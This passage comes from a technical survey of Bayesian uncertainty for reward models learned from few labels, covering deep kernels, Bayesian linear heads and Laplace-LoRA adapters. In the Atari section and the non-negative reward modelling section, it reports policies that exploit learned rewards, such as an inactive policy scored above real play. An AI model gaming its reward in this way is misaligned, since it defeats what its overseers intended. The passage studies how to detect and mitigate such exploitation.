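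Wilson and colleagues' fit term doesn't penalize the kernel, because the kernel groups the episodes exactly as the coin did. Ober and colleagues warned that a kernel with enough freedom can raise the correlations with little effect on the fit. An ordinary kernel with one lengthscale doesn't have that freedom, so their warning applies to deep kernels and not to Gaussian processes in general.

### From high correlation to false confidence

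The posterior variance of a new episode's reward depends on the episode's correlations with the rated ones. Suppose every pair of episodes has a correlation of 0.99, the amplitude is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. After 40 ratings, the reward of a new episode has a variance of only 0.013, whatever the episode contains. If the kernel instead gave an unfamiliar episode correlations near 0 with the rated ones, the variance of its reward would stay near 1.

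A lengthscale that is too long has the same effect, but with an ordinary kernel this mostly happens when the ratings are all alike. A network can produce it even when the ratings differ, by placing the rated episodes along a line in order of rating. A nearly straight function along that line then fits them all.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, Ober (2022) connects this to feature collapse, in which the network maps all its inputs onto a low-dimensional surface. An episode unlike anything the expert saw can then be mapped close to a rated one and get its score and small variance. In the coin-toss example, any pool episode that is mapped to one of the two points gets a standard deviation of 0.02.

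This failure is worse for a reward model than for most other uses, because the variance was supposed to identify pool episodes that the labels give little information about. A pessimistic rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction would subtract almost nothing for those episodes.

Three symptoms show up in practice:

- The marginal likelihood keeps rising while the likelihood of held-out labels falls. With 40 labels, hold out eight at a time and retrain the network for each of the five splits. A network trained on all 40 has already used the labels it is being tested on.
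- Different random seeds give different rankings of the pool. The five runs on the toy problem are an example.
- The variance stays tiny on episodes that ought to be unfamiliar. Recordings from another task make a good test, as do episodes with features drawn at random.

Another useful check is to shuffle the 40 labels among the episodes and train again. If the marginal likelihood is about as high as it was with the real labels, it is measuring the network's capacity to memorize.

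### Freezing or constraining the network

The simplest remedy is to train the network on other data, freeze it and fit only the few kernel parameters to the labels. Ober and colleagues tested a version of this by predicting age from 20,000 photographs of faces. They pretrained a network, then either kept it fixed under the Gaussian process or continued to train it on the marginal likelihood. With batches of 100, further training gave the better average held-out score, −4.7 against −7.6. With batches of 200, it raised the training objective but lowered the held-out score to −10.4, while the fixed network scored −5.4. The standard errors were between 1 and 5, so these differences are rough. Their networks had also been pretrained on the same labels, which isn't an option with 40 labels.

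*DTI-GP* (2025) predicts whether drugs bind to proteins. To limit over-correlation, it leaves less for the deep kernel to learn. It uses features computed in advance from outside the task, including a 512-number vector for each protein from an existing network.

But a frozen network helps only if its features suit the new task. In *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022) fitted the same Gaussian process on several sets of fixed features, using 32 or 64 labeled molecules. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of held-out molecules on four tasks outside the networks' training data.

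| Features | Docking | Antibiotic | Antiviral | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed chemical fingerprint | 1.14 | 1.67 | 4.60 | 1.09 |
| Transformer pretrained on 2 million molecules | 1.53 | 2.39 | 4.80 | 2.20 |
| Network trained on many labeled tasks at once | 1.99 | 3.69 | 6.40 | 7.25 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 1.17 | 1.60 | 4.98 | 1.03 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.14 | 1.50 | 4.78 | 1.00 |

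On every task, the two large pretrained networks did worse than the fingerprint, which chemists designed by hand. Someone with 40 labeled episodes should therefore compare a pretrained network's features with a few hand-chosen ones before relying on the pretrained ones. The last two rows, discussed below, come from networks trained specifically to work under a Gaussian process.

If the network has to be trained on the labels, one can at least stop it from collapsing distances. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights, does almost nothing. As Ober explains, the network's outputs shrink and the Gaussian process shortens its lengthscale to match. A more effective constraint uses layers of the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$ and a technique called spectral normalization, which limits how far $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by at most a factor $L < 1$, then

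$$(1-L)\,\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le (1+L)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With two such layers and $L = 0.5$, any distance becomes between 0.25 and 2.25 times its original size, so the network can't map distant episodes to the same point. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this kind of network to keep its deep kernel from being overconfident on new data.

The constraint preserves distances between the network's inputs, which helps only if those distances reflect meaningful differences. On raw camera images, it would preserve pixel distances, and the network was needed because those are a poor measure of similarity. The constraint makes more sense on 512 features from a good pretrained network. Ober adds that these methods still need a validation set for tuning, and he leaves open whether deep kernels can fail in ways other than feature collapse.

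*From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an additive deep kernel, recast as a Bayesian last layer, outperformed existing deep kernels and overfitted less.

### Changing the training objective

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, proposed training on the conditional marginal likelihood instead. It splits the labels into two sets and scores how well the model predicts set $B$ after conditioning on set $A$:

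$$\log p(y_B \mid y_A) = \log p(y) - \log p(y_A).$$

This objective rewards a model for predicting the remaining labels from part of the data, rather than for the probability of generating every label from the prior alone. Wilson, also a co-author of this paper, and his colleagues report that deep kernels trained with it perform better than those trained with the ordinary marginal likelihood, especially on small datasets. Ober disputes the evidence because the experiments trained each model for only 100 optimizer steps. In his experience, that is far too few to show the final result of training with either objective, and his own toy runs used 10,000.

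The coin tosses suggest that he is right to worry. When we condition on 20 of the marks, ten of each kind, and score the other 20, the network that memorized all 40 scores +27 on the conditional measure, and the pure-noise model scores −28. The conditioning doesn't help because the optimizer still uses both sets to train the weights. Stopping after 100 steps might help more than the new objective, since it gives the network less time to memorize.

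The evidence for sampling the weights is stronger. Ober and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the toy network's weights and sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves. The overfitting disappeared, even on the smaller subset of points, and the uncertainty outside the data was wider than under the ordinary Gaussian process. On the face photographs, they used an approximate sampler that needs less computation. The held-out score was 0.42, compared with −4.7 for the deep kernel that was pretrained and then trained further in the earlier comparison with batches of 100.

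Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is slow on large datasets because each move needs gradients over all the data. With 40 labeled episodes, these gradients are quick to compute unless the network is very large. Scoring the pool is the slow part, because every sampled network has to run on all two million steps. The result also depends on the prior over the weights, and Chen and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind fully Bayesian deep kernels are strong and often unrealistic.

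### Training on the unlabeled pool

Semi-supervised deep kernel learning (Jean, Xie and Ermon, 2018) trains the network to fit the labels while minimizing the predictive variance on unlabeled inputs. The aim is to learn features that place unlabeled inputs close to labeled ones, so that the labels inform as many predictions as possible. Wilson and colleagues list its use in estimating poverty from satellite images among the successes of deep kernels.

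This method is risky for a reward model that has to report its own uncertainty, although it is attractive in the running example, which has 500 unlabeled episodes for every labeled one. Feature collapse is the easiest way to make the variance small everywhere, and the objective now encourages it directly. Even if the predicted rewards improve, the variance on the unlabeled episodes can no longer be used to detect unreliable predictions, because training has pushed it down. Users of the method should measure uncertainty on episodes held out of the unlabeled training set, or by some other means.

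### Learning the kernel on other tasks

Labels from other tasks can train the network in place of the 40 labeled episodes. Patacchiola and colleagues (2020) introduced deep kernel transfer, which trains the network and the kernel parameters together to maximize the average marginal likelihood over many tasks. For a new task, the Gaussian process conditions on the new labels without refitting the network or kernel parameters.

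Chen and colleagues argue that this assumes too much by giving every task the same noise level, amplitude and lengthscale. Their method shares only the network across tasks. For each training task, it fits the kernel parameters to a small labeled set, measures how well the resulting model predicts the task's remaining labels, and adjusts the network to improve those predictions. Memorizing the small set doesn't help, because the predictions are scored on other molecules.

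The method was trained on 4,938 drug discovery tasks and tested on 157 others, with between 16 and 256 labeled molecules per task. It beat every competitor at every size when classifying molecules as active or inactive. When predicting numerical activity, it was significantly better than deep kernel transfer from 64 labels upwards, but not at 16 or 32. So with 40 numerical ratings, the two methods might do about equally well. Refitting the kernel parameters of an already trained deep kernel transfer model brought no gain, so the benefit came from training the network to work well after refitting.

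Few people have 4,938 labeled tasks for a robot or a software agent. A company that has collected 40 labels on each of a hundred earlier tasks has a similar but smaller dataset, but the molecular results don't show how few tasks the network can train on without overfitting them. An earlier task also helps only if its expert cared about similar things.

### An in-context Bayesian reward model

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, apply the same principle to language models without a kernel. Their reward model reads several example comparisons in its prompt, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and then judges a new pair. It learns the expert's standard from these examples without updating its weights, which were trained earlier on a large set of preferences with 1 to 16 examples in each prompt.

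For each response, the model outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. The outputs for two responses define a Beta distribution over the probability that the expert prefers the first. The mean of this distribution is the Bradley–Terry probability $\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A concentration $\tau$, computed from the two confidences, sets how narrow the distribution is. The training loss falls when the model predicts the observed choice and rises with distance from a uniform prior. The prior term has weight $\lambda/N$ for $N$ examples, so it weakens as examples accumulate.

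On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 69.1% with 32 and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with no examples scored 70.2%, so for common preferences the examples only brought the model to about the same accuracy. Examples matter more when the expert's standard is unusual. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time, which a fixed reward model can't do.

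They also tested calibration in an unusual sense. They reversed some fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. The average gap between the two fractions shrank from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. In an ablation on another dataset, the penalty accounted for much of this calibration. With 32 examples, the gap was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.25 without it. With four examples, the weighted version barely helped, at 0.24 against 0.28.

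This test concerns the mean of the Beta distribution and not its width. The theory gives a reason to be suspicious of the width. Hong and colleagues prove that, under a uniform prior, the loss is lowest at a concentration of

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

With their preferred $\lambda$ of 0.1, this optimum is 82 for eight examples and 402 for 40, whether or not the new pair resembles any of the examples. A trained network won't reach it exactly, but the loss pushes the confidence it outputs towards a value set by the prompt's length. A Gaussian process with a sound kernel would instead be more uncertain about an unfamiliar episode.

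Hong and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training a small language model on mathematics. They gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples and multiplied each utility by its confidence. The trained language model solved 53.8% of a 500-question test, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for one trained on exact answer checking. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 the figure was 50.2%, so the advantage depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

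## Putting a Bayesian linear head on frozen features

Freezing the network leaves only a small model to fit to the labels. The simplest choice is a linear model, which predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. A Bayesian linear head keeps a posterior over the weights instead of a single value for each. Practitioners also call it a Bayesian last layer or a neural-linear model, because it replaces the final layer of an ordinary reward model.

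### The posterior

Let $x$ be the feature vector of an episode. In the running example, $x$ is the average of the episode's 100 step vectors, so it has 512 entries. The model is

$$r(x) = w \cdot x, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1} I).$$

The prior precision $\alpha$ sets how close to zero the weights should be before any labels arrive. Stack the 40 rated vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let the expert's errors have variance $\sigma_n^2$. The posterior of the weights is then exactly Gaussian, with covariance and mean

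$$S = \left(\alpha I + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma_n^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{S X^\top y}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

A new episode has a mean reward of $\bar w \cdot x$ and a variance of $x^\top S x$. The same weights also give each step a reward of $w \cdot \phi_t / 100$, and these step rewards add up to the episode's reward.

Comparisons need the Laplace approximation. For comparison $j$, let $d_j$ be the preferred episode's features minus the other's, and let $p_j$ be the fitted Bradley–Terry probability of the expert's choice. The peak of the posterior and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior) are

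$$\hat w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_j (1-p_j)\, d_j, \qquad H = \alpha I + \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, d_j d_j^\top,$$

and the approximate posterior is $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, H^{-1})$. With 40 comparisons, the sum in $H$ has a rank of at most 40, so without the prior term $\alpha I$ the matrix would have no inverse.

This model is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Under the prior, the rewards of two episodes have covariance $x \cdot x' / \alpha$, and any set of them is jointly Gaussian. The posterior means also agree, because

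$$\frac{S X^\top}{\sigma_n^2} = \frac{1}{\alpha} X^\top \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} X X^\top + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1},$$

as one can check by multiplying out both inverses. Software can therefore invert either a 512 by 512 matrix or a 40 by 40 one and get the same answer.

### What 40 labels leave undetermined

Scale the features so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the pool. A typical vector then has a squared length of 512, and $\alpha = 512$ gives its reward a prior variance of 1. Let the noise variance be 0.1.

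The matrix $X^\top X$ is zero in at least 472 directions, and the posterior equals the prior there. If the 512 features were independent, only about 8% of a new episode's squared length would lie in the 40 labeled directions, and its reward would have a posterior variance of 0.93, compared with 0.09 for a rated episode. Comparisons would reduce the variance even less than ratings would. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, comparing two unrelated episodes lowers the variance of their reward difference by at most a third.

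Real network features are usually correlated, which helps. If the pool varied in only 20 directions, the variance of a new episode's reward would fall to about 0.08 after 40 ratings. The other 492 directions would keep their prior variance, but no pool episode would have a component in them. A principal component analysis of the 20,000 pool vectors shows how many directions the pool varies in, without any labels.

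If the pool spreads over hundreds of directions, the prior determines most of the reported uncertainty. Dividing $\alpha$ by four doubles the standard deviation of a new episode's reward in the independent case, from 0.96 to 1.92. Doubling every feature, which can be just a change of units in the network's output, has the same effect.

The length of a single vector matters for the same reason. Doubling $x$ doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of the reward, so an episode with large activations looks more uncertain than one with smaller activations in the same proportions. An episode whose features are all zero has a predicted reward of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, whatever the labels were. A squared-exponential kernel has neither property, because it gives every input the same prior variance.

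### Different episodes with the same features

The head computes the mean and variance of the reward from the feature vector $x$ alone, so if the frozen network maps two episodes to the same vector, they get the same mean and variance, however different they are.

A missing hand-chosen feature causes the same problem, but a gap in a network's features is harder to notice because its outputs have no names. For example, an overhead camera can't distinguish a block inside the box from a block held just above it. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, after ten ratings of +1 for a block inside the box, the model predicts a mean reward of 0.99 for a block held above it, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

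The variance formula has no term for uncertainty about the network itself. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticizes last-layer methods in general for this, arguing that they can't properly forecast uncertainty when data are sparse. The paper presents an alternative method, which could bias the comparison, but the limitation follows directly from the formula.

A quick check is to watch each labeled episode's nearest pool neighbour in feature space. If the expert would rate the two episodes very differently, the features leave out something that matters. Averaging over steps creates more such pairs because, like the sum kernel, it ignores their order.

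### Sampling the head from rankings

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used a Bayesian head to learn rewards for Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, started with 12 recorded episodes per game, played by partly trained agents. Ranking each game's episodes by score gave 66 pairwise comparisons with no human error.

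A network turned each game state into 64 features. The researchers trained it on the same 12 episodes to predict actions, future states, the number of steps between two states, and the rankings, and to reconstruct the image. They then froze it and summed the features over each episode. They used a Bradley–Terry likelihood, but instead of a Gaussian prior they fixed the length of $w$ at 1. Drawing 100,000 samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo took only about five minutes on a laptop, because each proposal needs just 12 inner products between vectors of 64 numbers.

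Policies trained on the posterior mean or the most probable reward scored higher than the best of the 12 episodes in all five games. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on one of these rewards scored 488 and the other scored 135, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which. In a separate evaluation, the policy trained on the mean scored 497 and the other scored 134, so the mean probably did better.

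The features depended on the labels. Without the ranking objective, the policies scored 0 in Enduro and under 200 in Beam Rider, where they scored over 5,500 with it. The comparisons were therefore used for the features and again for the posterior, which tends to make a posterior too narrow.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether they could use the posterior to detect a policy that exploits the reward. They scored a policy that never acts, which in some games survives until the emulator stops. The table compares it with policies that play properly. The fifth percentile is a pessimistic estimate of the total reward under the posterior.

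| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted mean | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Never acts | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Seaquest | Best partly trained | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Never acts | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
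| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Never acts | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

The predicted mean ranks a policy that does nothing above the partly trained policy in all three games. Ranking by the fifth percentile corrects this in Beam Rider and Breakout, but in Breakout it also gives the best policy by far the lowest value. Summing features over thousands of steps produces a very large vector, which magnifies any disagreement among the sampled weights, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

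In Seaquest, the samples consistently gave the wrong answer. The predicted mean divided by the number of steps is 0.025 for both policies, so the learned reward was mostly for staying alive, and averaging over steps would only have produced a tie. Adding one ranked episode of the inactive policy lowered its predicted mean to −322 and its fifth percentile to −578. In Breakout, adding one episode each from the inactive policy and the high-scoring one corrected both estimates. With a pool of 20,000 episodes, these results are a good reason to save a few labels for the episodes that score highest after the first fit.

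The model also misranked two Beam Rider policies when both ran for 2,000 steps. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 649 and the one trained on the true score scored 2,135, but the model's mean and fifth-percentile estimates of return were both higher for the lower-scoring policy.

An ensemble of five networks gave the inactive policy the lowest predicted mean in every game, including Seaquest. But in Breakout and Seaquest it ranked the weakest partly trained policy above the better ones. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off weights, often failed to flag the inactive policy.

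### A Laplace head that chooses comparisons

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a language-model reward model. That layer has about 512 parameters, so they could compute the exact Hessian, which would be impractical for a whole language model.

The algorithm uses the posterior to select comparisons. For each prompt, it samples a reward function from the posterior and takes the answer that scores best under it. It then picks a rival answer based on both how strong the rival is and how uncertain the model's prediction of the winner is.

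The test used Pythia-70M, a small language model, with another reward model in place of the human annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on 500 unseen prompts, averaged over three runs, was 59.7% when pairs were chosen by strength and uncertainty with equal weight, and 56.1% when they were chosen at random. Choosing by strength alone gave 59.3% and by uncertainty alone 59.6%, so the experiment doesn't show that seeking uncertain comparisons helped. With 3,500 comparisons, a single run gave 63.5% for strength alone, 58.7% for uncertainty alone and 54.9% for random pairs.

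Cercola and colleagues fine-tuned the last two layers, about 6 million parameters, so the features weren't frozen. They measured accuracy but not calibration, and left policy training with human raters to future work. Their method completed 4,000 queries on a mathematical test function with ten inputs, while a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650, but that advantage disappears with 40 labels.

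### Weights that can't be negative

A Gaussian prior lets a feature raise or lower the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* instead uses gamma priors, which allow only positive values and favour values near zero. Each answer gets a vector of non-negative factors, and the reward is the inner product of that vector with a non-negative weight vector shared by all answers. An answer that activates none of the factors therefore gets the lowest possible reward, whereas a Gaussian head with centred features would give it an average reward.

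With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter language model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 64.5% to 72.5%. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, the model matched a standard reward model trained on 20,000. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between answer length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

These results are weak evidence about a head on frozen features, because training also adjusted the language model. The distributions are also only loosely Bayesian, because the training objective multiplies both prior terms by 0.00001. The standard variational objective would use a similar value, 1/40,000, for the shared weights but 1 for each answer's factors, so the spread of those factors is a doubtful measure of uncertainty.

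The reported gains from training policies on this reward model also need correcting. The paper reports average gains across eight benchmarks of 12.2 points for one language model and 6.6 for another. However, averaging its benchmark scores gives starting averages of 67.5 and 62.1, not the printed 62.8 and 55.7, which reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the remaining gain comes from one trivia benchmark. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the first model after training 51% of the time and its starting point 31% of the time.

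### Evidence from other prediction tasks

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, trained the mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$ of a head directly, by maximizing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For ratings, the bound is

$$\sum_i \left[\log \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid \bar w \cdot x_i, \sigma_n^2) - \frac{x_i^\top S x_i}{2\sigma_n^2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

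where $q$ is the fitted distribution of the weights and $p$ their prior. With frozen features, the best $q$ is the exact posterior from the closed-form solution, so 40 ratings don't need this method. It is more useful for success labels, large datasets, or training the features at the same time.

In their closest experiment to the running example, they classified film reviews as positive or negative from the frozen features of a language model with 175 billion parameters, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 labels. With the smaller label sets, the Bayesian heads had much better likelihoods and calibration than an ordinary small network on the same features. However, an expert's view of a 100-step episode may not be as easy to predict from a language model's features as sentiment is.

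Results on image classification were less consistent. The table gives the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) for networks trained to recognize 10 or 100 kinds of object.

| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Laplace approximation on its last layer | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Variational last layer fitted after training | 0.024 | 0.063 |
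| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The Laplace head cut the error by almost two-thirds on one dataset and nearly doubled it on the other. A Bayesian last layer can therefore make calibration worse, so its settings need checking on each new task.

An ordinary Gaussian process gave better likelihoods than the variational head on five of six standard regression datasets with few inputs. This is another reason to compare a network's features with a few hand-chosen ones.

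Harrison and colleagues also tested the variational head on a decision problem that Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek introduced in 2018. An agent chooses among five actions, and the best rewards are confined to small regions that it has to discover. On the hardest version, the variational head lost 24% as much reward as a random agent, and an earlier neural-linear method lost 53%. Both methods put a Bayesian linear model on neural features, so most of the difference came from how they were trained.

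A diagonal covariance matrix would be a mistake with 40 labels. In the independent-features example, the best diagonal approximation gives both rated and unrated episodes a variance of 0.56, but the exact values are 0.09 for rated episodes and 0.93 for unrated ones. A full matrix for 512 features has only 262,144 entries, so there is no need to approximate it. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses a full covariance matrix for small datasets and a diagonal one for ImageNet, a large image collection.

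### Settings to fix before scoring

Features are normalized with means and standard deviations from the pool, which takes no labels. If these are computed over steps and applied to every step before averaging, the same weights can score both episodes and steps. Features that are almost constant are best removed, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. Whitening is best avoided because it gives every direction of feature space the same variance. If the pool varies mainly in 20 directions and the rest is faint noise, whitening scales the noise up to the size of the signal, and the variance of a new episode rises from about 0.08 back to 0.93.

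Scaling every episode vector to the same length gives all episodes the same prior variance. It also discards the vectors' original lengths, which may carry information about the reward, so it is worth comparing scaled and unscaled vectors on held-out labels.

**Prior precision.** Choose the prior variance of an episode's reward first, then set

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average of } \|x\|^2 \text{ over the pool}}{\text{prior variance of the reward}}.$$

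For example, if the 40 ratings have a variance of 4 and repeated ratings of the same episodes suggest a noise variance of 1, the reward has a variance of 3. With an average squared length of 512, $\alpha$ is 512/3, or about 171. For comparisons, the choice probabilities set the scale. With a prior standard deviation of 1 per episode, a typical difference gives an 80% chance of choosing the better episode. A standard deviation of 3 raises that to about 99%.

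The repeated ratings matter because the marginal likelihood may not separate reward from noise. With independent features, the correlations between rated vectors are only about 0.04, so the likelihood depends almost entirely on the sum of the reward and noise variances. A reward variance of 1 with a noise variance of 0.1 fits about as well as a reward variance of 0.1 with a noise variance of 1. But an episode rated +1 gets a posterior mean of about 0.91 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

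Held-out predictions provide another check, and ratings don't require any refitting. With $C = XX^\top/\alpha + \sigma_n^2 I$, the error in predicting rating $i$ from the other 39, and the variance the model assigns to that error, are

$$\frac{[C^{-1}y]_i}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

If the squared errors are on average much larger than the variances, the model is overconfident. With comparisons or success labels, 40 quick refits provide the same check.

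The **bias term** is a constant added to every reward, usually implemented as an extra feature equal to 1. It needs a much wider prior than the other weights. Suppose the expert marks 36 of 40 episodes as successes. If the bias shares the other weights' prior precision of 512, its prior standard deviation is 0.04, and the model gives an average episode in the pool a success probability of about 51%. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the probability is about 90%.

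For ratings, subtracting the average rating has nearly the same effect as adding a bias term. Comparisons need no bias term, because it cancels in every difference $d_j$.

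## Extending the posterior to fine-tuned weights

A Bayesian linear head treats the frozen network's weights as fixed, so it can't tell apart episodes that the network maps to the same features. Training the network further on the labels might recover details that distinguish them, and a posterior over the retrained weights could reflect how uncertain it still is, after 40 labels, which details matter. A full posterior over billions of weights is impractical to compute, so researchers train a small set of extra weights and compute a posterior over those.

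### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction to it. A layer with input $a$ then outputs

$$h = W_0 a + BAa,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 at $r = 8$. The two small matrices are an adapter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, added adapters to LlaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, which left about 6 million weights to train.

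### From an adapter to a distribution over rewards

Their method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. For a reward model trained on comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Train the adapter in the usual way and call the result $\hat\theta$. The method treats this as the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$.
2. Compute the curvature at $\hat\theta$. Let $g_j$ be the gradient, with respect to the adapter weights, of the reward difference in comparison $j$, and let $p_j$ be the fitted probability of the expert's choice. The curvature (here the Fisher information) and the posterior covariance are
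$$F = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\, g_j g_j^\top, \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$
3. Linearize the network, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around $\hat\theta$:
$$r_\theta(x) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta).$$
4. Read off the reward of a new episode, which is now Gaussian with mean $r_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and variance $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$.

These formulas are the same as those for the linear head, with gradients in place of features. The mean is the trained model's ordinary prediction, so the method changes only the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues linearize the model because earlier work usually found that this gives better predictions than sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the full network.

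With 6 million weights, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore gives each $A$ and each $B$ its own block and ignores the curvature between blocks. Within a block, it uses a Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC), which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as a product of an input covariance and an output covariance. One factor is still 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. Yang and colleagues keep only its leading directions, ten in their example, and update them as each new vector arrives, so they never have to store the full factor in memory.

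Ignoring the curvature between blocks can overstate the uncertainty in the reward. Suppose an adapter adds $abx$ to the reward, where $a$ and $b$ are scalar weights with trained values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ and prior variances of 1. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 0.5 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so the linearized reward has a prior variance of 1.25. One rating of that episode with noise variance 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.09. With separate blocks for $a$ and $b$, it falls only to 0.16, because the rating mostly determines a combination of the two weights and separate blocks omit the correlation between them.

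### Memory and compute

Computing the curvature takes little extra time. Yang and colleagues recomputed it ten times over 10,000 training steps, which added between 2% and 14% to the training time and between 1% and 5% to memory use. They estimate that computing it once would add about 1% to the training time. An ensemble of three adapters triples the training time.

Prediction takes the most computation, because each new input needs a gradient as well as a forward pass. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Ensembles and sampling methods needed ten forward passes, but they used about as much memory as a single adapter because they run one sample at a time. Laplace-LoRA was slower than a single adapter, and its peak memory was far higher than any other method's and grew quickly with model size.

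### Calibration on question answering

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for the smallest training set, 640 two-choice questions from Winogrande, a test of common sense. Temperature scaling divides the model's outputs by one constant fitted to held-out labels. For the last two columns, the researchers held out a fifth of the training questions and used them to set that constant and the prior precision. Lower values are better throughout the table.

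| Method | Calibration error, no held-out labels | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error, with held-out labels | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 31.2% | 3.15 | 30.8% | 2.75 |
| Three adapters | 24.7% | 2.46 | not run | not run |
| Temperature scaling | not possible | not possible | 12.8% | 0.68 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8% | 0.98 | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1% | 0.60 | 7.8% | 0.66 |

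The single adapter answered 67% of the questions correctly, but it was so overconfident that its negative log-likelihood was far worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both choices equal probability. Laplace-LoRA corrected the overconfidence without changing the accuracy.

The output layer alone did much worse in the first two result columns, which suggests that uncertainty about the features matters a great deal, but much of its disadvantage there probably came from a poor prior precision. Most of the gap disappeared once held-out labels set the prior precision. On a Winogrande set four times as large, the output layer alone then had the lower calibration error, 3.8% against 4.8%.

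Simpler curvature estimates worked less well. Yang and colleagues found no consistent gains from a diagonal approximation, which ignores correlations between weights. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used a diagonal Laplace approximation on the classification head of a model with adapters and found only a modest improvement in calibration.

### A Bayesian reward model for language

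*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) then applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model. A LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on human preferences, served as the gold reward model, in place of a human judge. A policy with 1.4 billion weights generated two answers to each prompt in the Alpaca instruction dataset, and the gold model labeled the better one. The proxy reward model, with 70 million weights, learned from those labels through a LoRA adapter.

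They tested the proxy with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The policy's weights don't change, but a larger $n$ puts more pressure on the proxy's errors. The divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

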